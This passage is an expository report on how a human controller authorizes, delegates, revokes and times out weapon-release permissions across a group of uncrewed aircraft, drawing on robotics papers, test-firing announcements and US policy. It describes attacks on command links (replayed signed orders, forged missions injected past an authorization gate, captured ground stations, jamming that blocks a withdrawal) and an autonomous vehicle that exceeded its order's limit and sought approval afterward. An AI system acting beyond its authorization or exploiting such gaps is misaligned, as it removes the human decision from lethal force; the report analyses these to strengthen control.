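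A pool also requires more judgment from the controller, because he has to assess 12 pairings of aircraft and target in advance instead of three. For example, A3 may carry a heavier weapon than the other aircraft, and he may accept only a light one beside the house near T3. Under named allocation he gives T3 to another aircraft, but under a pool he has to notice the problem and write an exception.

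The restrictions that make named allocation safe also make it less flexible when circumstances change. If A2 crashes before it fires, no other aircraft may attack T2 until the controller gives a new permission, even if A4 is circling overhead with two unused weapons. If the targets are the three bridges, he must also reassess the other two strikes. A moving target causes less trouble, because A2 may still attack the truck as long as A2 keeps it in view and it stays within the permitted area. If A2 loses the truck and A4 sees it, A4 may not attack it.

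When authorization is divided by area and an aircraft is lost, nobody may attack the targets in its area until someone redraws the boundaries. Moving targets cause a worse problem. Suppose that A2 fires at T2 close to the edge of its area, and that the truck crosses into A4's area while the weapon is in the air. A4 detects an undamaged truck that is on the list and inside its area, so it fires too, and both aircraft have followed their orders. If all the targets move through all the areas, the number of possible pairs rises from three toward the pool's 12. The controller could forbid firing in a strip along each boundary, which lowers the risk but gives the targets a place to shelter from attack.

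Dividing authorization by role makes it easier to withdraw a permission, because the message has to reach only two aircraft instead of four. It also means that a target's movement does not change which aircraft may fire. But if A1 is lost, half of the usable weapons are lost too, while the four on A3 and A4 remain unusable. If A3 is lost, A1 may still be authorized to attack T2 but no longer be able to see it. A strike may also depend on what one aircraft saw and what another did, so both aircraft's records are needed to explain it.

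The pool works best when aircraft are lost or targets move, because any surviving aircraft may attack any target and the nearest one can follow the truck. But if A2 disappears without a report, the others still have full authority to attack T2 and cannot tell whether A2 has already used that authority.

The best method therefore depends mostly on how much the controller can trust the links between the aircraft. A pool with a shared count makes good use of aircraft that can communicate with each other. If they may lose contact, named allocation is the only one of the four methods that keeps the result within what the controller intended, wherever the targets go.

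### Passing authority from one aircraft to another

Named allocation would be less rigid if the aircraft could trade targets. For example, if A2 develops engine trouble and A4 is close to T2, it would be convenient for A2 to pass its permission to A4. Whether it may do so depends partly on what the controller allowed and partly on how software should treat delegated authority.

Militaries have published little about this, but robotics researchers have written about it. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for fleets of general-purpose robots, such as one that carries a package and one that opens a locked door for it. The design separates four kinds of authority that ordinary language doesn't distinguish. Request authority determines whether one robot may ask another to do something, and execution authority determines whether the other robot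 may do it. Override authority determines whether the request can move ahead of others in the queue or interrupt other work. Audit authority determines whether someone must record the exchange, and where.

In this scheme, one aircraft's right to request an attack never gives another aircraft permission to carry it out. A2 may properly ask A4 to attack T2, but A4's permission has to come from somewhere other than A2. Requests can also form a chain, from A2 to A4 and then from A4 to A1, but each step has to pass its own check. Otherwise the permission for T2 could pass from aircraft to aircraft until it reached one that the controller would never have chosen. Qin and colleagues also insist that a failure creates no new authority. A2's bad engine is a good reason to want A4 to attack, but it doesn't give A4 permission to do so.

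These rules leave the controller two sound ways to authorize a substitute to use weapons. He can name A4 as the substitute in his original order, or he can decide when the need arises. The robotics design allows for the second option because the outcome of a request can be "allow", "deny" or "review", and "review" sends the request to a human supervisor.

Even with a named substitute, A2 should give up its authority before A4 takes it. Messages are easy to copy, so a careless design could leave both aircraft holding the permission for T2. If A2 gives up its authority first and the message to A4 is lost, neither may attack, which is only an inconvenience. When the controller may treat a silent aircraft's target as free is a harder question that belongs with the discussion of lost links. A4 also needs its own view of the truck and a weapon that fits the controller's judgment about the surroundings,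 because receiving the permission does not make it as well placed as A2.

Qin and colleagues compared their design with two others in simulation, using four robots and five scenarios, for a total of 300 runs across the three designs. The first alternative used a central controller to assign all the work. The second split each robot into four software agents that negotiated separately. The researchers counted authority conflicts, or cases in which two or more parties claimed authority over the same action.

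| Average result | Federated design | Central controller | Four agents per robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Authority conflicts per run | 1.04 | 3.79 | 8.11 |
| Actions per run that broke a policy | 0.40 | 1.66 | 3.34 |
| Time to reassign a task or escalate it | 3.0 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

The comparison with the central controller deserves some suspicion because Qin and colleagues, as they acknowledge, built both rival systems themselves. In one scenario, two tasks needed the same robot to open a door, and the central controller assigned it both at once in 85 percent of runs because it ignored the robot's schedule. A competent central controller would surely keep a schedule. The simulated network also delayed messages but never lost one, so the results don't cover lost messages, the situation in which dividing authority is most difficult.

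The federated design itself averaged about one authority conflict per run, and two actions in every five runs went ahead despite failing a policy check. Such failures might delay a package in a warehouse, but in a group of armed aircraft, one conflict could send two weapons at T2. When the checks on which robots trusted one another were removed, conflicts rose from 1.18 to 1.65 per run, but the share of tasks completed also rose slightly, from 95 to 97 percent. Someone who judged a military system only by completed missions might therefore remove the checks too.

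The design's revocation rule would be wrong for weapons. When a supervisor revokes authority, the change applies only from the next request, so an action already under way continues. That is sensible for a robot halfway through a door, but a controller who withdraws T2 needs the withdrawal to stop an attack in progress, up to the last abort point, the latest moment at which anything can stop it. Qin and colleagues also say that their approach may not suit military operations, where a single commander may need to override individual robots quickly.

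### An order with contingencies

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving machines more freedom by extending mission command to them. Under mission command, a commander states a purpose and limits and leaves the method to subordinates. Under this proposal, a machine with part of a mission could split it further and delegate the pieces to other machines. A2 could pass T2 to A4 without asking, as long as the strike stayed within the commander's intent. This goes too far for attacks, because after two or three rounds of splitting it would be difficult to show that any person had decided on the strike that took place.

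Their worked example is still useful because it includes an instruction for when the plan fails, which the six fields lack. The example is fictional and involves no weapon. An uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to a hospital, and it offers the commander three routes. He picks a partly covered track, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and adds two contingencies. If its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, it must report at once. If leaving the planned route adds more than 5 percent to the journey time, it must notify him and recommend what to do.

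At first this works well. Dust makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down and informs the commander. Slowing down adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it failed in a communications dead zone, and immediately takes the detour. The commander receives the news partway through the detour and approves the change.

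Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working as it should, and for an ambulance it is hard to object, because a soldier was bleeding and waiting for an answer might have killed him. But the vehicle exceeded its limit, and the approval came afterwards. With a weapon, the same sequence would be an attack outside the scope of the authorization, followed by a commander's agreement that he would have permitted it. His agreement may affect how his superiors treat the error, but it cannot make the authorization valid at the moment of release, and if he disagrees, he cannot recall the weapon.

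The order also had a gap that the story does not address. It required the vehicle to notify the commander but did not specify whether to wait for his answer, or what to do if the message failed. The vehicle decided to go ahead because the purpose of the mission was to save a life. An aircraft whose mission is to destroy a truck could use the same reasoning to justify going ahead.

An order for T2 that closed the gap might run as follows:

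- A2 may release one weapon at the truck before 10:20, while the truck is on the road between the bridge and the village and no other vehicle is within 100 meters.
- If another vehicle comes closer than that, A2 holds fire and reports.
- If A2 cannot attack, it gives up its authority and reports this. A4 may then attack on the same terms, once it has its own view of the truck. A4 may not pass the authority on.
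- If the situation falls outside these terms, the aircraft holds fire until the controller answers. No answer means no permission.

The order is longer than "destroy T2", and a controller under pressure would not want to write three of them, but he could prepare most of the text before the mission and fill in only the target, time and aircraft. How long the first permission should last without contact is a separate choice, but the order's last line at least ensures that a lack of contact doesn't broaden it.

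### What the test firings show

Public evidence on how armed forces word such permissions for real aircraft comes mostly from test announcements. The most informative ones are about the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026, one of these jets, Anduril's YFQ-44A, fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. An Air Force spokesperson quoted in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) said the missile was inert and the target was virtual.

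The U.S. Air Force press release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's largest weapons programs, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the weapon employment sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

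The statements are compatible, but they fit both a narrow and a broad scope of authorization. On a narrow reading, a person picks one target and orders one aircraft to attack it, and the parameters cover later details such as the exact moment of launch. Most of the fields would then hold a single entry: one aircraft, one target, one weapon. On a broad reading, the pilot sets an area, a period and a kind of target, and the aircraft attacks whatever fits. The Air Force could still say that a human decided to release the weapon, but the pilot would have decided earlier and without knowing what the missile would hit. Such an aircraft would probably count as an autonomous weapon system under the US directive.

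The narrow reading is more likely. The press release also says that the aircraft will not employ weapons autonomously, and it calls them semi-autonomous. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), Anduril vice president Mark Shushnar said that the company's software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage that target, and the aircraft fired as instructed. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) adds that the person who gave the command was on the ground, which the official release does not mention. It also attributes the human decision to a standard protocol that forbids autonomous release. If the article means general US policy, it is wrong, because the Air Force's commitment covers only this program.

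The release also doesn't make clear whether the "operator", who makes the decision, and the "pilot", who sets the parameters, are the same person. In combat, a pilot in a nearby fighter could set the limits and someone at a ground station could approve the shot. The authorization would then come from two people, and it would be valid only if each was entitled to do their part and knew what the other had done.

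The program's other aircraft, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay in November, in a test that the Air Force announced on November 30. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the target was again digital. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes passages from the announcement that are more modest than the July statements. They mention earlier flights to check that the aircraft carried out its operator's commands precisely, but do not mention pilot-defined parameters again. That omission is weak evidence of a change in policy.

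Both accounts describe a test with one aircraft, one missile and one target, so the tests provide little evidence about dividing authority. Only one pairing of aircraft and target was possible, so named allocation, areas, roles and a pool would all give the same result. The first firm evidence may come when several of these aircraft fly together. Both types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, and Rogoway reports that the Air Force wants at least 500 of the first generation by 2032.

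Two other countries have fired at real flying targets. In December 2025 the Royal Australian Air Force used a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat to hit a fighter-class target drone with an AIM-120, and Turkey's Kizilelma shot down an aerial target with a radar-guided missile. The reports by Breaking Defense and Rogoway mention these firings only in passing and do not identify who authorized them. To compare them with the American tests, it would help to know whether that person was on the ground or in another aircraft, and whether he or she approved the particular shot or a set of limits.

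A small-drone test in Florida comes closer to the problem of one controller and several targets. In a January 2026 press release, Auterion (2026), a US-based drone software company, announced that a single operator had commanded three strike drones, which destroyed three separate targets at Camp Blanding. The company said the operator could "assign objectives and authorize lethal effects", while the software handled navigation, formation, deconfliction and the final approach. Auterion sells the software, and in the same press release it declares the one-pilot, one-drone model obsolete.

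*U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that a defense official confirmed the outline of the January 8 demonstration. A single operator commanded three types of drone, which struck almost simultaneously. DefenseScoop counted four drones, including a "leader" that guided the other three toward a column of inflatable tanks. When asked, the official did not specify whether or how the drones had used AI.

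These drones are themselves the weapons, so each can attack only once. Three armed drones can therefore make at most three attacks, even if the software fails. This limit does not determine which drone attacks which tank. Three drones and three tanks make nine possible pairs, and if the permission is divided badly, all three drones could go to the same tank.

The public accounts don't give enough detail to show how Auterion's system prevented this. "Assign objectives" could mean that the operator matched each drone to a tank, which would be named allocation. He might instead have approved three tanks as a pool and left the matching to the software, if "deconfliction" covers choosing targets as well as avoiding collisions. The leader drone may only have guided the others, with no authority over the attack. If it also chose their targets, the operator's permission passed through one machine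 to three others, and each of those steps would need its own approval under the rules of Qin and colleagues.

Auterion called the test environment contested and operationally realistic, but neither account describes a failed drone, a dropped link or a moving tank. If the operator had lost one drone on the way, two would have remained for three authorized targets. Nothing published indicates whether he or the software would then have chosen which tank to spare.

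## How does an aircraft know that its authorization is genuine and current?

However a controller divides his permission, each aircraft receives its share as a radio message, and an enemy could transmit false ones. Before A2 treats a message as authority to attack T2, its software has to check who sent the message, whether that person now controls A2, whether anyone altered the text, and whether a later order has replaced it. While messages are getting through, computers can make these checks quickly, mostly with methods that banks and websites also use.

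### Forged, altered and repeated orders

Some drones accept orders without checking that they are genuine and current. Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, criticize MAVLink, a message format common on commercial drones, for lacking authentication and encryption. Its newer version can sign messages, but only if the user turns signing on. An army can send the messages over encrypted radios, which keeps outsiders off the network. But if the enemy captures a ground station, the station's radio will encrypt and deliver the enemy's orders just as it did the controller's.

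A digital signature lets the aircraft detect both forged and altered orders. The controller's computer uses a secret key to calculate a number from the text of the order, and the aircraft checks that number with a matching public key. The check fails if someone changes "one weapon" to "two weapons" in transit, or writes a new order without the secret key. A successful check identifies the key that signed the order, but not the person who used it.

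However, the signature on an old order stays valid. Suppose the controller permits A2 to attack T2 at 10:00 and withdraws the permission at 10:05. An enemy who wants to cause an unlawful strike can record the first message and retransmit it at 10:06 without decrypting it. The signature is genuine because the controller did sign that order. Security engineers call this a replay attack.

The usual defense is a sequence number inside the signed text. If the permission was number 41 and the withdrawal number 42, aircraft A2 stores 42 after receiving the withdrawal and then rejects anything numbered 42 or lower. The numbers also reveal missing messages. If A2 receives 41 and then 43, it has missed an order that may have been the withdrawal, so it should hold fire and ask for number 42.

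The scheme fails if A2 restarts in flight and loses its count, because number 41 then looks new. A change of controller can also cause problems. If the new controller starts again at 1, A2 rejects his orders. If A2 resets its count whenever the controller changes, the old recordings work again as soon as the first controller returns. One remedy is to number the periods of control as well, so that order 1 of the third period counts as later than order 41 of the first.

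An aircraft can also use timestamps to reject old orders. In the design by Rebolo and colleagues, a vehicle discards duplicates and any message whose timestamp falls outside a 400-millisecond window. The window has to account for the radio's usual delay. Messages took about 400 milliseconds to arrive on the army radios they tested, so without that adjustment a vehicle would reject many genuine orders.

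Timestamps also depend on the aircraft's clock. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, tested a safety monitor that rejects old sensor readings. When they froze its clock at a plausible time and stopped the sensors, the monitor kept accepting the last readings in all 10 runs. By the same logic, if A2's clock stuck at 10:10, A2 would treat a permission that ended at 10:20 as current for the rest of the flight. Even a working clock can cause errors. A draft of STANAG 4586, NATO's standard for controlling uncrewed aircraft, counts time in milliseconds from the start of 2000, in a field that fills up in 2034 and restarts from zero. Software that treated the order with the higher timestamp as newer would start rejecting new orders after the restart.

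### Who controls this aircraft now?

To reject genuine orders from a former controller, A2 needs an up-to-date record of who controls it now, and "controls" can mean several things.

The NATO draft for the standard's third edition divides control of an uncrewed aircraft into levels. At levels 1 and 2, a control station only receives the aircraft's sensor data. Level 3 covers control of the payload, level 4 control of the aircraft in flight, and level 5 launch and recovery. The levels are independent, and the draft's definition of payload includes weapons, so one station could fly A2 while another commanded its weapons. Under the draft, a handover may transfer control of the aircraft, the payload or both, so a controller who is told that he "has A2" should find out which of these he controls.

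Under the draft, every station and aircraft has its own identification number, and messages include the numbers of the station and the aircraft concerned. One reserved number addresses all vehicles, which would suit an order to hold fire much better than a permission to attack. A station asks for control by sending an authorization request, and the aircraft's side responds. The station may then use only the messages that belong to its authorized level.

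These provisions determine which station may command which aircraft. They don't cover who may permit an attack, and the draft deliberately leaves operating concepts to national forces. An identification number also doesn't prove who sent a command, since anyone can copy it. For encryption, the draft refers users to separate work. Details may differ in the edition now listed as current, NATO (2017).

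Control also has to be exclusive, or two stations could give A2 contradictory orders. Under JAUS, another standard for uncrewed vehicles, a component under control executes commands only from its controller or from a component with higher authority, according to OpenJAUS's *RequestControl*. This prevents two stations of equal authority from commanding A2 at once. It also lets a senior station take A2 away from its controller, who needs to know immediately, or he will go on believing that he can call off the strike on T2.

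Exclusive control is most likely to fail during a handover. Suppose one controller passes A2 to another at 10:10. If the second gains control before the first loses it, A2 has two controllers, and one may permit an attack that the other has just refused. If the first gives up control and the message to the second is lost, A2 has no controller. A gap is safer than an overlap, as it is when one aircraft passes a target to another, but here only if A2 holds no open permission during the gap. If it had permission to attack T2 until 10:20, it could attack during the gap, when nobody could stop it.

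A handover should probably suspend every open permission until the new controller confirms it. He has not looked at T2 or weighed the risk to people nearby, and he may not know that the permission exists. Confirming it would take some seconds, and a fleeting target might escape in that time. If a force decides that it cannot accept this delay, the new controller should at least receive a list of the permissions he inherits and be able to revoke each one.

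### Revoking a node or a permission

NC2S, a design by Rebolo and colleagues, puts identity and permission in separate electronic documents. An offline certificate authority gives each node, which may be a commander's terminal, a ground station or a vehicle, a certificate to establish its identity. The tactical commander then signs credentials, each covering one link in one direction, such as from ground station G1 to vehicle A1. That credential lists what G1 may do on the link, from observing to full control, and has a start and end time. A valid certificate alone does not give G1 the right to steer A1.

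Before a vehicle accepts a credential, it checks the commander's signature, the dates, the type of link and the keys of both parties. It also checks that the credential is not on a revocation list, and if its copy of that list is missing or out of date, it accepts no credentials.

The commander can take authority away in two ways. Revoking a certificate removes a node from the network, which is the right response if enemy soldiers capture G1. Every node that receives the revocation notice ends its sessions with G1. Revoking a credential closes one link but leaves the node in the network. The commander would do this, for example, to have G2 take over A1 while G1 continues to control A2.

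Both kinds of revocation are sent as lists. A node that receives one checks the signature, the dates and whether the list is newer than the one it has. If the list passes, the node replaces its old list and broadcasts the new one to its neighbors. Because each list replaces the last, an aircraft that missed one needs only the next, provided that the next repeats every revocation still in effect. Rebolo and colleagues claim only that rebroadcasting makes it more likely that every node gets the latest list. It can't guarantee this, since a node that none of its neighbors can reach will receive nothing.

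NC2S credentials do not name targets, so revoking one cannot withdraw authorization for T3 alone. In an armed system, revocation could even make an attack permission harder to cancel. Suppose A3 has already stored a permission to attack T3 when the commander revokes G1's credential for A3. The revocation closes the link, but nothing in the design cancels the stored permission, and G1 can no longer send a cancellation. An armed version would need an additional rule that revoking a credential also ends every attack permission received under it.

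Rebolo and colleagues built a prototype from four computers, one of which stood in for the vehicle. They ran it first entirely over Wi-Fi, then with tactical radios between the commander and the ground stations and Wi-Fi for the last link to the vehicle. They measured two ways to hand the vehicle from one ground station to another, running each test seven times.

| Handover method | All Wi-Fi | Radio between commander and stations |
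| --- | --- | --- |
| Revoke the old station's credential and connect the new station | 275–304 milliseconds | 1.20–1.82 seconds |
| Keep both stations connected and change what each may do | 49–87 milliseconds | 0.97–1.84 seconds |

Each handover has two steps that may overlap, so the lower figure in each range is the average time for the slower step and the upper figure is the sum of both averages. The ranges therefore don't show best and worst cases. Subtracting the lower figure from the upper suggests that the revocation itself took about 30 milliseconds by Wi-Fi and 0.6 seconds by radio. None of these figures includes the commander's reaction time. The radio figures also appear to assume that he already had a session open with the ground station, because opening one took about 16 seconds.

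Both methods can produce the handover errors described above. If the new station's credential arrives before the old station loses its own, both stations can briefly command the vehicle. If it arrives afterward, neither station has control in the meantime. Over a radio link, the overlap might last about a second, which is long enough to send an order to attack.

The researchers did not test a group of vehicles or what happens when a list fails to arrive. They argued that the design resists attack but did not try to break into it. The invented case shows what could happen with more than one aircraft. Suppose that G1 controls A1 and A2, and that at 10:05 the commander learns that the enemy has captured G1. He broadcasts a new list, but a ridge blocks every route to A2 except the one through G1.

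| Time | A1 | A2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:05 | Receives the new list and ends its session with G1 | Keeps the old list |
| 10:06 | Rejects an order from G1 to attack T2 | Accepts the same order |
| 10:08 | Broadcasts the list again | Clears the ridge, receives the list and ends its session with G1 |

For three minutes, the two aircraft treat the same station differently, though both apply their rules correctly. Whoever holds the captured station can make matters worse by not forwarding the revocation list to A2. Rebolo and colleagues expect enemies to delay revocation lists in this way, and their design limits the damage by giving every credential an end date.

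The commander's display could reduce the danger further by showing which aircraft have confirmed the new list. Until A2 confirms it, he should assume that A2 still accepts orders from G1. At 10:08 A2 no longer accepts them, but the danger may remain because A2 may still hold the permission it accepted at 10:06.

### An authorization gate in simulation

NC2S controls who may send commands. Borghoff and colleagues put a check later in the process, between a confirmed threat and the order to act on it. In their simulation, two drones and a ground vehicle, all running real autopilot software, guard a stretch of coast against a small intruding drone. A radar and a radio-frequency sensor must both detect a suspicious object, and a camera must then confirm it as a threat.

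The software's authorization gate releases a mission only if a threat confirmation and a supervisor's authorization for the same target are both valid at the same time. A confirmation expires after 10 seconds and an authorization expires after 15 seconds. The mission sends one drone to intercept the intruder and the ground vehicle to observe it, and none of the vehicles fires a weapon.

In 20 runs, the supervisor refused approval. The software confirmed the threat an average of 43 times per run but never released a mission. Another 40 runs, half with conflicting sensor reports and half with a camera confirmation that came too late, also produced no missions, but earlier stages stopped them, so they did not test the approval gate. In each of 60 runs with an approval, a mission followed.

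Twenty runs without a failure are limited evidence of reliability, because a gate that failed one time in ten would still have a 12 percent chance of passing all 20. Borghoff and colleagues calculate that, at 95 percent confidence, their results rule out only failure rates above about 16 percent for tests run 20 times and about 28 percent for tests run 10 times. The true rate in this scenario is probably far lower, because software that checks a simple condition does not fail at random. But every run used the same scenario on the same computer, so the results give little assurance about other situations.

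No person took part; a script issued the supervisor's decision, in most runs without delay. When the researchers delayed the approval by 5 or 10 seconds, a mission still followed in all 20 runs at each setting, but no mission followed when they delayed it by 20 seconds. The intruder stayed in the camera's view for only about 8.5 seconds, and the last confirmation expired 10 seconds later, so there was no longer a valid threat to act on after about 18.5 seconds.

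Borghoff and colleagues conclude that the authorization gate ensures that no mission comes before an approval, but not that the approval comes in time. The draft of STANAG 4586 leaves a similar gap, because it sets no maximum delay for messages between the control station and the software that translates them for the aircraft. A late withdrawal is more serious than a late approval, because it may lead to deaths rather than a missed target.

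Letting each confirmation last longer would give the supervisor more time to think, but he might then approve an attack based on an outdated picture. The simulation already had a small fault of this kind. The software dated each confirmed threat from the moment it combined the evidence, so camera evidence that was already up to about two seconds old counted as valid for another 10 seconds. The same error would occur if A2 dated its view of T2 from when the image arrived rather than when the camera took it.

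An early version of the software had a worse fault: an approval stayed in force for its full 15 seconds, and each new confirmation of the threat released another mission under it. The software treated each mission as new and assigned it to whichever drone was nearest at that moment. As the intruder moved, the nearest drone changed, so both drones were sent toward the same target and collided, although nobody had forged or replayed anything. The fix was to assign each target only once, however many missions arrived for it. Permission to attack with one weapon must likewise release only one, however many requests arrive under it.

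The gate also checked only the missions that passed through it. When the researchers placed a forged mission directly on the internal network, downstream of the gate, the software accepted it and sent a drone toward a building. In every run, a separate safety monitor stopped the drone before it hit the building, but the monitor checked only for obstacles, so it would presumably have let the drone continue over open ground.

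In a related test, researchers corrupted the software that steers the drone. When that software was responsible for obeying the safety monitor, the drone hit a building in all 10 runs. With an independent gate between the steering software and the autopilot, the drone hit nothing in 10 runs. An armed aircraft should therefore verify its authorization at the last point before weapon release, in a component that the rest of the software cannot bypass.

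### Genuine orders and bad judgments

Borghoff and colleagues also switched off the simulated sensors and fed in forged radar, radio and camera reports of a drone that did not exist. The software confirmed the threat in all 20 runs. A mission followed in each of the 10 runs in which the scripted supervisor was set to approve, and in none of the 10 in which he was set to refuse. Every authorization in the approved runs was genuine, current and matched to the reported target, even though that target did not exist.

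A human supervisor might have noticed that something was wrong, but only if he had evidence besides the forged reports. An honest mistake would also pass the checks. Suppose the display labels a bus as the truck T2, and the controller approves the attack after a brief look. His signature is valid, the sequence number is the latest, nobody has revoked his credential, and he is the only person in control of A2. The software can establish that he approved an attack on the vehicle marked T2, but not that he looked closely enough to identify it.

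## What happens to the authorization when the link is lost?

Signatures, sequence numbers and revocation lists help only while messages reach the aircraft, and eventually some will not. A ridge can block the signal, an antenna can fail, or an enemy can jam the radio. In each case, the controller sees only that A1 has stopped answering. A1 is still flying with two weapons and a stored permission, so someone has to decide beforehand how long that permission should remain valid.

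### The American rule of 2012

For about ten years, US policy had a specific rule for lost or degraded communications. It appeared in the first version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and covered semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed platforms or integrated with them. If communications were degraded or lost, the system must not select and engage on its own any target or specific group of targets that an authorized person had not already selected. A 2017 amendment updated the directive's titles and references but left the rule's wording unchanged.

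The rule bars new selections but does not cancel earlier ones. Suppose an operator selects targets T1 and T2 at 10:00 and the link fails at 10:05. The aircraft may not attack a tank that drives into view at 10:06, but it may still attack T1 and T2. If people at T2 surrender at 10:07 and the operator tries to withdraw permission, the message will not reach the aircraft, and an attack on T2 would not violate the rule.

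The rule also requires only that an authorized person has selected the target, which is weaker than permitting an attack on it. An authorized operator might mark T3 as a target at 10:00 but put off deciding whether to attack it. Read literally, the rule would not stop an aircraft that then lost its link from attacking T3. The drafters probably assumed that a selected target was also a permitted one.

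The rule also allowed exceptions, despite the word "must". It was one of the conditions for ordinary approval, and a weapon that did not meet those conditions could still go ahead after senior review. A designer could therefore have proposed an aircraft that picks new targets when it loses contact.

### What the 2023 version omits

The policy section of the 2023 directive, as Scharre reproduced it, omits the sentence. The paragraph that used to contain it now gives only the exemption from senior review for semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. Scharre did not mention the omission, but he commented only on the changes he thought most significant. The official text could restate the rule in its later sections on testing and review, though that would be an odd place for it.

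The omission changes less than it seems to, because an aircraft that selects its own targets when the link fails is acting autonomously under the directive's definition. If its designers intend this, the aircraft has an autonomous mode and needs senior review, much as it would have in 2012. The exemptions for operator-supervised weapons probably wouldn't apply, because the operator can't stop an engagement without a link to the aircraft.

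The directive no longer contains a design requirement that engineers could test directly. Suppose a badly chosen default makes A3 attack the wrong truck whenever it loses contact. Under either version of the directive, testers can cut the link and watch what A3 does. The 2012 text gave them a specific requirement on which to fail the design, but under the 2023 text they have to rely on general requirements about unintended engagements and sufficient confidence.

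A change of one verb made another provision stricter. The 2012 version required a weapon that could not complete an engagement within the intended time to terminate it or "seek" more input from the operator before continuing. The 2023 version replaced "seek" with "obtain". An aircraft that has lost its link can seek input by transmitting a request that nobody receives, as the ground vehicle did before its detour in the example by Hepworth and colleagues, but it cannot obtain any, so it now has to terminate the engagement. However, this provision applies only when the aircraft cannot stay within the intended limits. If A2 can still strike the truck on the permitted road before 10:20, the provision does not require it to hold fire, even without a link.

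The revision that the White House ordered in June 2026 could restore the 2012 sentence. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), the revision is meant to make autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article, argues for hard-coding human control instead of relying on definitions. The 2012 sentence was a modest example of that approach. A stronger version would also limit how long an aircraft that has lost its link may keep the targets it already has.

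### Three rules for a silent aircraft

A force could choose among three rules, all of which have weaknesses under jamming. An aircraft's authority to attack could end as soon as the link fails. It could continue for targets the controller has already approved, as the 2012 directive allowed. Or it could last until a set time, which the controller keeps extending while in contact with the aircraft.

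| Rule | The enemy jams the link before the attack | The controller tries to withdraw during the jamming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority ends at once | No attack takes place | Authority has already ended |
| Authority continues for approved targets | The attack can go ahead | The message is lost, and the attack can still follow much later |
| Authority lasts until expiry | The attack can go ahead before expiry | The message is lost, and the attack can follow only until expiry |

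Under the first rule, an enemy can disarm all four aircraft by jamming their link. The group would then be least useful near a well-equipped enemy, and its commanders would be under pressure to switch the rule off.

The second rule keeps the group armed but lets jamming block a withdrawal of the authorization. This could happen unintentionally, if the soldiers at T2 surrender while their own army's jammer is still running ten kilometers away. An enemy could also do it deliberately. In his letter, Gallego asks how the department will prevent foreign manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm, and blocking a withdrawal would be one method of doing that.

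Setting an expiry time on the authorization reduces two problems caused by jamming but eliminates neither. Jamming can still disarm the aircraft, but only if it lasts until the authorization expires. It can also still prevent the operator from withdrawing the authorization, but only until that time.

In practice, the first two rules are extreme forms of the third, so the designer is choosing how long the authority should last. An aircraft can detect a lost link only by noticing that expected messages have not arrived. If the station sends a signal every second and A1 treats the link as lost after three missed signals, "at once" means about three seconds. The first rule therefore sets a very short expiry, while the second sets none.

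A link can also fail in only one direction. If A1 can transmit but not receive, the controller may send a withdrawal, still see live video, and may well assume that the withdrawal worked. Live video doesn't confirm that A1 can receive orders, so the display should show the last order that A1 confirmed. If A1 can receive but not transmit, renewals still reach it, and its authorization could continue even though the controller can no longer see its video. The station should therefore stop sending renewals when it stops receiving data from A1.

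The period can differ from target to target. An air-defence radar in an empty field will probably still be a lawful target after ten minutes, but a supply truck beside an occupied house may stop being one within seconds. The controller could let A1's authorization to attack the radar last ten minutes without contact, and let A3's authorization to attack the truck expire almost immediately. His duty to cancel an attack that becomes unlawful continues during an outage, but he may be able to do little about it then, so he has to take many of his precautions when he sets the period.

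Whichever rule applies, A1 can still avoid other aircraft, keep recording and return to base if it loses the authority to attack.

### The arithmetic of expiry

Computer scientists call a permission that expires automatically a lease. Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced the idea in *Leases* (1989) for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, the server needs that computer's approval to change the file. If the computer stops responding, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change, whether the computer crashed or only lost its connection. A controller likewise may be unable to tell whether a silent aircraft has crashed or only lost its link. *Leases* does not discuss weapons, so applying its method here is an inference.

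Suppose the controller renews A1's authority over T1 for 60 seconds at second 0, and A1's clock may differ from his by up to 1 second. The controller then stops receiving messages from A1. At second 10, he withdraws the authority because he wants A2 to take over the target.

| Second on the controller's clock | Controller | A1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Renews authority over T1 for 60 seconds | Receives the renewal |
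| 10 | Sends a withdrawal and gets no confirmation | Receives nothing and still holds T1 |
| 60 | Sees that the period has ended | May still fire if its clock is slow |
| 61 | May give T1 to A2 | Can no longer fire at T1 |

For 51 seconds after the controller withdraws the authorization, A1 can still attack T1. A1 has no way to find out about the withdrawal, and the authorization still passes all of A1's own checks. If the controller assigned T1 to A2 at second 15, two aircraft could attack the same target while his display showed only A2 as authorized.

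A2 can safely receive the authority at second 61 at the earliest, but it may not be safe for A2 to fire then. A1 may have released a weapon just before its authority ended, and that weapon could still be in the air. The controller should therefore wait for the weapon's longest possible flight time and then look at T1 again. A1's silence alone doesn't show that it can't attack, so he can skip the wait only if he has good evidence, such as A3's camera showing A1's wreckage on the ground.

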